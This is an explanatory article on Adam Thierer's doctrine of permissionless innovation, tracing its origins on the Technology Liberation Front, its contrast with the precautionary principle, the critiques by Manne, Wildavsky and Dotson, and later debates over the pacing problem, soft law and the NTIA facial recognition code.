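# Permissionless innovation: the doctrine developed on the Technology Liberation Front

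## What does "permissionless innovation" mean, and where did the doctrine come from?

Permissionless innovation is the position in technology policy that anyone should be free to try out a new technology or business model without first asking the government, and that whoever wants to restrict one should have to show that it will do serious harm. Internet engineers and companies already used the phrase when Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made it the name of a general doctrine about how governments should treat new inventions. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which is broadly the idea that regulators should act on a possible danger before anyone has proved it.

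Thierer worked out much of the doctrine on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog whose stated purpose is "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". Its contributors were mostly libertarians from Washington think tanks. One of them, Eli Dourado, argued in a 2015 post on the blog that Bitcoin's underlying technology makes unimpeded payments more beneficial, so a society that wants to maximize welfare should put up with more harm from shady transactions than before. Thierer was president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation and then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that promotes market-oriented ideas and published his book on permissionless innovation. He later moved to the R Street Institute in Washington.

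### The two definitions

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, begins with "the permission question" of whether the creators of a new technology must seek the blessing of public officials before they develop and deploy it. He answers that trying out a new technology or a new kind of business "should generally be permitted by default". Unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society, its makers may carry on, and people can deal with any problems later. The opposite answer is the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that innovations should be "curtailed or disallowed until their developers can prove" them harmless. The harms he has in mind include not only injury but also harm to cultural norms, existing laws and traditions.

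This is a strong version of precaution. The best-known official wording, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is much weaker. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Governments are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty about such threats as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures. The principle does not require developers to prove that their products are safe. Thierer's version is closer to the Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental advocates put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. He did not invent this strong version, but someone who accepts the Rio wording could agree with much of his criticism of the strong one.

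Thierer's two positions differ in their policy default, which is what the law allows or forbids before anyone has proved anything. In a talk at Arizona State University, published on the Technology Liberation Front as *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything?* (2017), he described his aim as setting defaults "closer to green lights rather than red ones". He also prefers *ex post* remedies, which apply after harm has occurred, to *ex ante* rules, which apply before a product is released.

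Nest's Internet-connected thermostat illustrates the difference. When Google announced in January 2014 that it was buying Nest, privacy advocates worried about what the company would learn about people's homes. Under an *ex ante* rule, Google might have to satisfy a regulator about its handling of household data before selling the thermostat, and doubt about the risk would keep it off the market. Under an *ex post* regime, Google could sell it despite that doubt, and a customer could sue or a consumer protection agency could step in if the company misused the data.

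Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a reporter that without safeguards "up front" users would lose control of the data they generate. Thierer replied, and repeated on the Technology Liberation Front, that such a device could have warned him of freezing temperatures at home while he was traveling, in time to save his pipes. He argued that individuals should weigh such benefits against the privacy risk themselves. Both arguments have merit, since a rule set in advance can block a product that most buyers would have liked, and a lawsuit after a leak cannot make the information private again.

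In the 2017 talk, Thierer also conceded that supporters often use the phrase loosely. He thought most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and that few want to abolish any law or agency. That is a weaker claim than his definition, because a legislature can take its time over new rules without moving the burden of proof onto the people who ask for them.

### Who coined the phrase, and whose permission did it mean?

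Nobody has established who first used the phrase. The usual candidate is Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the Internet's basic protocols. CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) credits him, as does Taylor Dotson, a critic of the doctrine. The law and economics scholar Geoffrey Manne also credits Cerf in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014), but the only evidence he offers is that he had been "reliably informed". The Guardian (2012) instead credited Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford scholar of Internet law.

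Thierer looked for the first person to use the term but did not find one. In an endnote to the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) calls its origin "recent but uncertain" and says it had been popular in Silicon Valley, and common in policy discussions, since the mid-1990s. In his 2017 talk, he said that people sometimes also suggest Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. He thought her remark was the most concise statement of the idea he had heard. But Hopper does not seem to have used the phrase "permissionless innovation", and she could just as well have been talking about permission from a boss as from a regulator.

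Internet engineers contrasted permissionless innovation with the old telephone networks, where only the local operator could build and offer new services. Daigle (2014), in an Internet Society article titled *Permissionless Innovation*, gives the World Wide Web as the model case. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the software without asking any central authority, and people who found it interesting downloaded it and started using it. Jari Arkko, chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, discussed the same idea in the IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013). Daigle reports his view that good standards supply building blocks that other people can use for their own purposes.

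Permissionless innovation in this sense operates within existing law. The draft outcome document of NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil on Internet governance, called for rules that "continue to allow permissionless innovation", and commenters read the phrase as an attack on the rule of law and on intellectual property. Daigle wrote in response that the phrase meant removing barriers to entry and had never meant innovation without rules.

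Manne objected to a different use of the term. In 2009 Cerf had defended net neutrality, the policy that Internet service providers must treat all traffic alike and may not charge websites for better treatment. Cerf wrote that successful companies had launched their services "without the need to negotiate special arrangements with Internet Service Providers", and he called this "permissionless innovation". Manne thought that applying the term to permission from private firms corrupted the idea. He argued that almost all commercial activity depends on contracts, and that nobody complains about the "permission" a tenant needs from a landlord. In his view, such agreements and the revenue they bring help people produce things together, while government permission does not and too often protects incumbents.

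Manne made the same objection about copyright. When the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a company that sent broadcast television to its customers over the Internet, Aereo's chief executive asked whether the country was moving toward "a permission-based system for technology innovation". Manne replied that the executive really wanted to use other people's programs without asking them.

The two senses lead to opposite policies. If service providers threaten innovation, permissionless innovation is an argument for regulating them, and The Guardian (2014) quoted van Schewick's phrase "an architecture for permissionless innovation" to describe what net neutrality had created. But if the threat comes from governments, net neutrality is itself an *ex ante* restriction, imposed, as Manne complained, without evidence of actual harm. Manne later added a note to his post accepting that Cerf had coined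 the term with private obstacles in mind. He admitted that this made his own version the "bastardized" one, but said the original conception was wrong.

He allowed one exception, that permission might be a problem where "a true monopolist" imposes it, and much of the net neutrality dispute depends on this exception. A business that dislikes one landlord can usually rent from another, but a website can reach a household only through the provider the household has chosen. The comparison with a landlord looks weak in places with only one or two providers.

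Thierer's permission question refers to "public officials", so his doctrine, like Manne's, is about permission from government. He too invokes Cerf, citing a 2012 newspaper article for the claim that permissionless innovation produced the Internet's economic benefits, and he explains the term as the freedom to offer services without regulators' approval. But in 2009 Cerf gave part of the credit to the absence of private gatekeepers, so the Internet's success supports Thierer's version less clearly than he suggests.

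### From blog posts to a book

Several of the doctrine's themes are older than its name. In August 2009 Thierer and Berin Szoka, then colleagues at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, posted a paper on the Technology Liberation Front that compared campaigns to restrict objectionable speech with campaigns to regulate online privacy. They argued that both rest on the belief that ordinary people are too ignorant or too busy to decide for themselves, or that everybody shares the same values. They drew on the "third-person effect", sociologist W. Phillips Davison's 1983 hypothesis that people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. Their main example was Gmail. Privacy advocates had wanted to stop Google from matching advertisements to the contents of users' email in 2004, but five years later nearly 150 million people were using the service.

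Thierer's 2010 essay, "Are You An Internet Optimist or Pessimist?", divided the history of thinking about technology into two camps. He was never happy with this division and later called it "crude and overly-simplistic". He came to prefer a scheme by the journalist Joel Garreau, whose *Radical Evolution* (2005) describes "Heaven" and "Hell" scenarios and a third, "Prevail", in which people muddle through and bend technology to their own purposes. Thierer said "Prevail" summed up his outlook.

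Thierer (2013) moved from attitudes to law in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, a long article for a Minnesota law journal. A technopanic is an intense public, political or academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. Thierer argues in the opening pages that advocates use fear to persuade citizens that they can avoid a threat only by taking particular steps, which are often rules that anticipate harm, on the model of the precautionary principle.

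Thierer's 2014 book lists several causes of such panics. Parents forget that their own elders complained about earlier gadgets. Critics remember the past as better than it was. Media outlets and companies that sell protection against online dangers profit from alarm. The third-person effect is also on the list. These causes may well explain why people tend to overrate new risks, but they cannot show that people have overrated a particular one, since a nostalgic parent or a self-interested security firm will sometimes be right.

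Thierer used the phrase in the title of a post on March 4, 2013, "Who Really Believes in 'Permissionless Innovation'?". Later that year he wrote posts on "hypothetical horribles" and on the line between ethics and policy. By January 2014, when he posted about Nest, he had worded both definitions almost as they appear in the book he was about to publish. He says in its preface that he adapted much of the text from his articles, blog posts and filings to federal agencies.

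In the book, he extended the idea mainly to the physical world. He complained that many Internet advocates praised permissionless innovation online but ignored it elsewhere, and he argued that the same freedom should cover industries built on "atoms" as well as those built on "bits". This was a more demanding claim than the idea's original users had made. Berners-Lee could release the Web without anyone's approval partly because faulty software of that kind was unlikely to injure a bystander.

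The expanded 2016 edition keeps both definitions nearly unchanged. Thierer added a comparison of American and European policy and a discussion of innovators who move to countries with friendlier rules. He also added a section on when precaution makes sense, which readers of the first edition had asked him about most often. The preface now includes the caveat that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position that denies any role for government", and that some precaution may sometimes be necessary if a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it.

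### Are the labels loaded?

Thierer placed his definitions in a larger story drawn from the writer Virginia Postrel. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Postrel contrasted "dynamism", which treats progress as decentralized experiment and mistakes as correctable, with "stasis", the wish for a regulated and engineered world. She divided the supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who want stability and would restore a real or imagined past, and technocrats, who accept change as long as someone manages it according to a plan. Thierer took from her the ideas that this divide cuts across left and right and that fear helps the supporters of stasis.

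In the 2014 edition he then merged Postrel's reactionaries and technocrats, "to simplify matters", and called them all technocrats. He also gave them a common tool, the precautionary principle, where she had mostly described attitudes. The result is tidier but loses a distinction, because an official who wants safety data on one product, and would approve it the next day, ends up in the same camp as people who dislike change altogether.

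Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir regard the choice between innovation and precaution as a false dichotomy and "bad theatre", according to *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Emotional AI's summary of their 2021 paper. The paper, *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, uses the European Union's draft rules on AI as a test case. The draft would have banned a few practices outright, such as AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways that could harm them. For many other systems, it relied on transparency and codes of conduct, which Thierer himself recommends.

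The example shows that one law can combine both approaches, but it is weaker evidence that they don't conflict. The same draft required makers of "high-risk" systems to pass an assessment before selling them, which is the kind of permission Thierer opposes. He later wrote on the Technology Liberation Front, in 2022, that many hybrid approaches lie between the two poles. He still considers the crucial issue to be which pole the initial legal default is closer to.

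He had anticipated the complaint about labels. In a November 2014 post on the Technology Liberation Front, he compared his own pair of terms with Postrel's and two similar pairs: "preservationists" and "modernizers", from the economist Robert Atkinson, and "fortress" and "frontier", from Robert Graboyes, a colleague at Mercatus. He noted that all four writers favored one side and had "a polemical purpose in mind". Critics might therefore say that "we have stacked the deck in our favor", since few people would want to be called stasis-minded preservationists.

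He kept the labels anyway, arguing that they help readers understand the philosophical differences behind people's policy preferences. He added that critics of technology seldom state the opposing view clearly or name their own, and he invited them to suggest better terms. This is a fair defense of using labels, but it hardly addresses the charge that these ones are slanted. The 2016 edition prints the pairs in a table, with "fear of risk and uncertainty" in one column and "embrace of risk and uncertainty" in the other.

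In the 2017 talk he was more generous to the other side, saying that the precautionary principle has many versions and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He also said that neither camp has produced a widely accepted definition of technological harm. The lack of a definition is at least as much a problem for him as for his opponents, because his own default gives way only to proof of "serious harm".

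## How does the argument for allowing innovation by default work, and how strong is it?

Thierer argues that restrictions destroy benefits that nobody sees, that people learn what is safe mainly by trying things, and that they adapt to the disruption that follows. He concludes that whoever wants a restriction should have to justify it. This reasoning is persuasive for most consumer gadgets, but much weaker where harms stay hidden for years or cannot be undone.

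### The cost of what never gets built

Thierer takes the first step of the argument from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who distinguished the visible effects of a policy from those that people overlook. The victims of a dangerous product that a regulator approves are easy to identify, but people usually never find out that a product it blocked would have helped them. Economists call this forgone benefit an opportunity cost, and Thierer thinks officials routinely neglect it.

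One of his examples is Free World Dialup, which offered free voice calls over the Internet in the early 2000s. On the advice of its American lawyers, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed after 18 months. Skype's foreign founders had not waited for an answer, and they gained a two-year head start. Free World Dialup eventually shut down. The story comes from one of the company's lawyers, and the loss fell more on the firm than on the public, since callers could use Skype instead. Still, it shows that a company can lose ground to competitors by asking for permission, even if the regulator grants it.

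Bastiat's point also applies to the benefits of regulation. People whom a safety rule saves from injury don't know it saved them either, so counting only visible effects can understate a rule's benefits as well as its harms.

To show how much is at stake, Thierer cites a 2010 US Department of Commerce paper that linked innovation to three-quarters of American growth since the Second World War. He also cites two surveys that put technology's share of growth in Western countries at 30 to 34 percent. He presents these findings as consistent, although the first figure is more than twice the second. Both are large, but neither measures how much growth a particular rule prevents. The postwar figure covers decades in which aircraft and new drugs already needed government approval.

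### Learning from mistakes

For the second step, Thierer relies on Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who studied risk. Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, responded to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a few days earlier. He argued that critics of nuclear power were demanding trials with a guarantee against error, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and their makers fix the faults as they gain experience, so a society that allows fewer trials also leaves more errors uncorrected.

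Wildavsky developed the idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988), the book Thierer quotes, and added that blocking new things can itself be dangerous, because existing hazards continue to do harm that a new technology might have reduced. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes Thierer making the same point about planes, trains and automobiles, which were all risky at first and became safer through repeated failure. But governments also began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in the 1920s, so aviation did not become safe by trial and error alone.

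Wildavsky was less one-sided than the slogan suggests. In the 1979 letter he wanted a balance between anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, and resilience, the capacity to recover from it afterwards. He would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils, since "leaving everything to resilience would overload capability for response". Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error might lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

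By 1988 Wildavsky had moved further toward resilience. Short (1990), reviewing his 1988 book and several others in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. This exception depends on knowledge, whereas the one in 1978 depended on how bad the outcome would be. A poorly understood catastrophe would therefore justify anticipation on the earlier view but not on the later one.

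Wildavsky also argued that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards keep appearing. Short replied that scientists have only just discovered many of these "new" hazards, often through public health monitoring in which governments took an active part. If so, some of the gain in safety came from the anticipation that Wildavsky distrusted.

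### Adaptation and the burden of proof

The third step is that people adapt. Thierer describes a cycle of initial resistance, gradual adjustment and eventual acceptance. In 1858 *The New York Times* complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth", but people soon came to depend on it. He admits that adapting can be messy and sometimes requires legal remedies.

His examples are mostly technologies that people decided to keep, such as the telegraph and the telephone. Asbestos and leaded gasoline would be less reassuring examples, because societies adapted to them largely by banning them after decades of illness.

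Thierer derives his rule about the burden of proof from all this. In his 2017 talk, he restates the case as five claims. Innovation matters more than anything else to long-term human well-being, and people learn a great deal through continued trial and error. Constraints should therefore be a last resort, policy should respond to evidence of "concrete potential harm" instead of worst-case hypotheticals, and flexible remedies after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls in advance.

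The fourth claim is more moderate than the book, where Thierer asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". The book's wording apparently requires someone to get hurt before a regulator may act, while a failed crash test might be enough under the 2017 wording. The later version is easier to defend, but it gives regulators considerably more room to act.

Even if innovation as a whole is the main source of prosperity, it doesn't follow that every innovation, from a new app to a new pesticide, deserves the same presumption.

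### Does the history of the Internet support the argument?

Thierer's main evidence is the Internet. Its predecessor, the ARPAnet, was a US government network, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email over it for commercial profit was "both anti-social and illegal". The government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s. Websites, online shops and search engines then multiplied faster than most people had expected.

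A series of permissive policies followed:

- The Telecommunications Act of 1996 avoided regulating the Internet like older media.
- Section 230, a provision passed with that act, protected online services from most liability for what their users post.
- In 1997 the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* recommended that the Internet develop as "a market driven arena not a regulated industry".
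- A 1998 law barred discriminatory taxes on the Internet.

The commercial opening is good evidence that the old restrictions had made people forgo large benefits. But a government had placed those restrictions on a network it was paying for, and lifting them was different from deregulating a private industry. Commerce also didn't create everything that spread afterwards. The handbook's warning shows that students were already using email in 1982, and Berners-Lee wrote the Web at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory in Geneva.

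Section 230 fits the doctrine awkwardly because it blocked lawsuits rather than removing a requirement to ask for permission. Thierer usually recommends lawsuits as the alternative to such requirements, yet he thinks today's Internet would probably not exist without the law. If he is right, the Internet flourished partly because some of the people it harmed could not sue the platforms.

Thierer then compares the United States with Europe, which adopted a restrictive directive on personal data in 1995. He reports that 11 of the world's 15 most valuable Internet companies were American and none were European, and that nine of the ten companies on a 2014 list of the most innovative were American. The second figure is weak support because the nine include 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, which were already huge long before Internet policy existed. He also says that Airbnb alone was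 worth more than all of Germany's billion-dollar technology companies combined. That count must leave out SAP, a German software company that was worth several times as much as Airbnb.

The American lead in Internet companies was real, but policy is only one possible explanation:

- **Capital.** Jonathan Barnett, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that the American technology economy relies on venture capital to fund entrepreneurs who challenge established firms.
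- **Market size.** An American start-up could reach a huge domestic market in one language, while a European one had to cross borders and translate.
- **Public research.** Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, points out that even the supposedly permissionless Internet came from government-funded research and infrastructure, and depends on countless regulations and standards.
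- **Culture.** Thierer himself quotes observers who say that business failure carries a greater stigma in Europe.

His comparison doesn't separate these causes. A better test would compare similar firms that were and weren't affected by a single rule change, before and after it. He also complicates the contrast in his chapter by praising Britain, then a member of the European Union, for welcoming drones and driverless cars more readily than the United States did. The evidence makes it plausible that permissive policy helped American firms, but not that it was the main reason for their success.

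### What if the mistake cannot be undone?

An example with invented numbers shows when allowing a technology by default is the better policy. Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and bringing society 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful and does 30 units of damage a year for as long as the harm continues. One government allows it immediately, while another first requires two years of tests, which always reveal whether it is harmful.

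If people can stop any harm after a year, the permissive government expects a benefit of 90 (0.9 × 10 × 10) and a loss of 3 (0.1 × 30), for a net gain of 87. The cautious government avoids the loss but gives up two years of benefits, so it expects a gain of 72 (0.9 × 10 × 8). If nobody can stop the harm, the permissive government's expected loss rises to 30 (0.1 × 30 × 10).

| Expected net gain | Allow at once | Test for two years first |
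|---|---|---|
| Harm stops after one year | 87 | 72 |
| Harm lasts all ten years | 60 | 72 |

The result also depends on how well the regulator works. If the tests took four years, caution would yield only 54, and allowing the technology at once would be better even if the harm were permanent. This is the strongest point in Thierer's favor, since real approval processes are often slow and never perfectly accurate.

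But people also have to notice the harm. If that took six years, the two policies would be equal at 72, even though the harm was reversible all along. An average also doesn't reflect the possibility of ruin, because a loss that destroys a society leaves nobody to benefit from later trials.

Trial and error therefore works only when people can notice, survive and correct the errors. A bad search engine meets all three conditions, because users see poor results and switch, but a chemical that causes cancer after twenty years does not. It also matters who survives. A country can rebuild a collapsed bridge, but the people killed on it don't benefit from the lesson. Short made a similar complaint about Wildavsky, who added up benefits and harms across society but paid little attention to how they were distributed.

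### When does Thierer accept precaution?

Thierer answers part of this objection in the 2016 edition. He writes that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as obvious examples. He also favors more prudence with human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human.

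He turned the book's recommendations into a paper called a "10-Point Blueprint" and then, as he explained on the Technology Liberation Front, published a condensed version with Michael Wilt, the *10-Point Checklist for Public Policymakers*. Its ninth point allows "targeted legislation or regulation" where there is potential for clear, catastrophic, immediate and irreversible harm.

Two of the criteria, immediacy and probability, are hard to justify. The immediacy test excludes harms that build up slowly, which trial and error handles worst. An improbable catastrophe fails the probability test however large it would be, and some people describe the danger from advanced AI this way. In the illustration above, precaution is still the better choice when nobody can stop the harm, even though it has only a 10 percent chance of occurring.

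Thierer says benefit-cost analysis should determine when precaution makes sense. But an analysis that multiplied the probability of a harm by its size could justify a restriction that his criteria rule out. He adds, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that steps to avert one catastrophe may create another. This is a good reason to examine a precaution carefully, but it applies equally to fast and slow catastrophes.

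Even outside these exceptions, the doctrine leaves governments a substantial role. People could still sue for injuries, broken contracts and trespass, and existing laws on health, financial and children's data would stay in force. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If officials need something more, Thierer prefers disclosure requirements to bans. He would also have every new technology rule expire within two years unless lawmakers renew it, which would be a problem for rules against harms that take longer to appear.

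Much of this depends on the courts, and Thierer and Wildavsky disagree about strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm even without negligence. Thierer lists it among the tools that let the law adapt to new products. Wildavsky thought it had spoiled the system. According to Short, he complained that it made lawsuits work like regulation, so that firms held back useful products for fear of being sued. Short himself made nearly the opposite criticism, citing research finding that tort law had neither deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear nor adequately compensated the victims.

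The checklist makes the problem worse. Its fifth point is that policymakers should rely on the common law, but its fourth is that makers of 3-D printers and some robots may need limited immunity when other people misuse their devices. Thierer and Wilt would hold the misusers responsible instead, which works if the victim can find the misuser and the misuser can pay.

### Democracy, victims and the purpose of innovation

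Taylor Dotson, who studies science and technology in society, calls the doctrine "innovation without representation" because he thinks it takes decisions away from the public. Regulation is the main way people who are neither customers nor shareholders can influence a technology, and he argues that the doctrine denies it to them. When Airbnb avoids hotel taxes, for example, it undermines the funding for inspections that protect guests.

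Thierer could answer that he is addressing elected lawmakers, who remain free to reject his advice, and that Congress passed Section 230. He could also point to his claim that many existing rules, such as those for taxis, protect established companies more than the public. Dotson concedes that some private taxi services are corrupt, but he mentions a cooperative in Alexandria, Virginia, whose roughly 225 drivers own the business and help run it. Thierer's answers would show that the doctrine is compatible with elections, but not that people with little money or evidence could meet the burden of proof.

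Dotson also finds Thierer too confident about adaptation. He writes that workers who lose their jobs to automation are unlikely to describe themselves as creatively adapting. In a new section on this worry in the 2016 edition, Thierer cites research that companies making extensive use of industrial robots had added 1.25 million jobs in six years. But companies may buy robots because they are growing, and the figure leaves out workers at their competitors. Thierer concedes that retraining is slow, and that telling people to get over it can be "downright insulting".

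Thierer and Dotson each call the other's side technocratic. Thierer uses the word for supporters of central control, while Dotson uses it for leaving technology to innovators and markets, beyond the reach of politics. Both accuse their opponents of letting a small group decide for everyone else, so the word does little to settle the argument.

A more practical worry is that remedies come too late. In *Permissionless Innovation or Precautionary Principle*, a 2016 post for a Minnesota law journal, Konschuh notes that most firearms rules concerned sale and distribution, and so did not cover guns that people make for themselves, such as 3-D-printed ones. Waiting for a tragedy before regulating could cost lives, and the tragedy might then lead to the strict rules that supporters of permissionless innovation fear.

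Defenders of permissionless innovation usually reply that the prospect of a lawsuit deters harm. That is reasonable for a car manufacturer with assets and a reputation, but a person who prints a gun at home has little of either. Thierer's better answer in this case is that regulators may be unable to stop something so decentralized. If so, a rule made in advance might fail too, but this is a point about enforcement and doesn't help the victims.

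In an essay for the Federmann Cyber Security Center in Jerusalem, Yuval Goldfus argues that innovation and even economic growth are only means to a happy and flourishing life. Companies track Internet users many times a day, mostly without their knowledge, and he doubts that the resulting growth makes anyone happier. He would accept slower innovation in return for better-informed decisions.

As Goldfus acknowledges, Thierer does not treat innovation as an end in itself. Thierer could add that richer societies tend to be healthier, and that regulators have no special knowledge of what makes people happy. But the book's conclusion gives Goldfus some support, because in it Thierer quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that "Progress is movement for movement's sake" and the writer Clay Shirky's view that "freedom is the right thing to want for society" whatever the net value of its results.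 Someone who values the freedom to innovate for its own sake has a reason to tolerate some harm that a benefit-cost analysis would count against it. That position is coherent, but it differs from the claim that permissionless innovation makes people better off.

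## How would technology be governed if law falls behind it?

Because Thierer prefers remedies after the fact, his doctrine depends on courts and agencies that can respond once a problem appears. But he also thinks they are falling further behind because of the pacing problem, the growing gap between how fast technology changes and how fast law adapts. He expects informal arrangements to fill much of that gap, and innovators to ignore some of the laws that remain.

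### The pacing problem

In a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer borrowed his statement of the problem from Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and he mostly welcomed the resulting gap.

Thierer blames technology, society and politics for the gap between law and technology. Engineers combine chips, sensors and software that keep getting cheaper and more powerful, so an advance in one field speeds up others. People quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, so governments find it hard to take them away. Government has also become less able to adapt, a condition he calls "demosclerosis". In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, Thierer (2020) gives the smartphone as an example. Regulating telephones was simpler when one line came into each home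 and people used it only for calls, but a smartphone is also a camera, a map, a shop and a television.

Downes's word "exponentially" describes computing power better than it describes cars or medicines. A slow legislature also matters only where the law has to change. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the law rarely has to, because the general law of contract, injury and crime already covers most new products. "Fraud is still fraud", he writes, and however fast technology moves, the law "must not chase it". His argument is convincing for fraud committed with a chatbot, but less so where older law doesn't clearly recognize the harm, as when a shop scans the faces of passersby.

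### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a harder version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are visible, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

Many scholars of science and technology conclude that governments should act early, while a technology is still easy to change. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, for example, wants "upstream" control over how developers introduce potentially harmful technologies. He considers this better than regulating after a technology is entrenched or something has gone badly wrong.

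Thierer rejects this conclusion in his post on the Technology Liberation Front. He sees the dilemma as the pacing problem with a precautionary solution built in, and he complains that its adherents rarely explain what they would do. He also objects to the solutions they do propose, such as a Federal Robotics Commission, which he thinks would restrict products because of hypothetical harms.

The first half of the dilemma gives him a better argument, because an early regulator doesn't know which harms to prevent. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a summary of two chapters of his 2020 book, reports his view that most ethical problems become known only once people use a technology. But the second half of the dilemma is an equally strong argument against waiting. Collingridge advised favoring technologies that people could still correct later, which requires neither good forecasts nor a ban.

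Regulation has worked better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine may still emit known pollutants, so regulators can understand the danger without fully understanding the engine. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads but later brought their emissions under control. The article also cites estimates that annual deaths from American coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 because of tighter controls.

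Many people died before the controls arrived, and catching up does not help if the damage is irreversible. The article also finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define.

Thierer calls himself a "soft" technological determinist, meaning he thinks technological change drives social change but also responds to social pressure. A "hard" determinist believes that technology develops by its own logic whatever society wants. On the soft view, governments lose more control over some technologies than others, and they also gain new tools. Thierer cites the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that modern transport and communications helped big government grow in the twentieth century. This position is sensible, but it gives no general reason to leave technology alone, and someone still has to work out how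 much control is possible in each case.

### What is soft law?

Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, that governments adopt through formal procedures. Soft law creates expectations but is not directly enforceable. It includes guidance documents, codes of conduct, agency workshops and "multistakeholder" negotiations among companies, officials and advocacy groups.

Hagemann, Huddleston Skees and Thierer (2018), in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, describe "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by these informal tools. Their slides for a February 2018 conference list examples from across the US government, including guidance on automated vehicles, medical apps, small drones and Internet-connected devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone issues more than 100 guidance documents a year. The practice dates back to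 at least 1906, when the FDA's predecessor had to explain that its published opinions on the new food and drug law were advisory and did not have the force of regulations.

The authors call their conclusions "somewhat reluctant". They expect soft law to keep spreading despite doubts about its legitimacy, and they adapt Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting it may be the worst form of technological governance except for all the others. In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, Hagemann adds that conservatives dislike the latitude soft law gives agencies, while progressives think it fails to restrain companies.

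In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) calls soft law the "new normal". He sees a further reason to use it for social media, where the First Amendment severely limits formal regulation.

### A code for facial recognition

The US Commerce Department's attempt to write privacy rules for facial recognition supports the progressives' complaint. In 2012 the Obama administration asked Congress to enact a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights". Congress didn't, so the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies and advocates together to negotiate codes.

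NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official record, describes the goal for facial recognition as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". No company would have to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission could act against one that promised to follow it and didn't.

Meetings began in February 2014. Trade associations for the biometrics and online advertising industries took part, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and several consumer groups. They discussed definitions, the storage of face data and how long companies could keep it. In June 2015, after 11 meetings, all nine privacy advocates who had stayed until then walked out.

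The advocates gave their reasons in a joint statement published by EFF (2015). Industry representatives could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission to use facial recognition. The advocates could not even get them to agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

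Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the design of the process, because companies had "no incentive" to agree to anything that might constrain their business. Another of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on, partly because of state laws. The trade associations were therefore defending weaker protection than their own members provided.

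The remaining participants met three more times and agreed on a text in June 2016. NTIA's three-page *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* mostly encourages practices without requiring them. Companies should preferably disclose their policies, post notices and let people control some sharing of their face data with outside firms. Before deploying the technology, they should "consider" whether enrollment is voluntary. The text doesn't apply to security uses, such as catching shoplifters. One footnote refers to "personal wellness data", apparently left over from another document.

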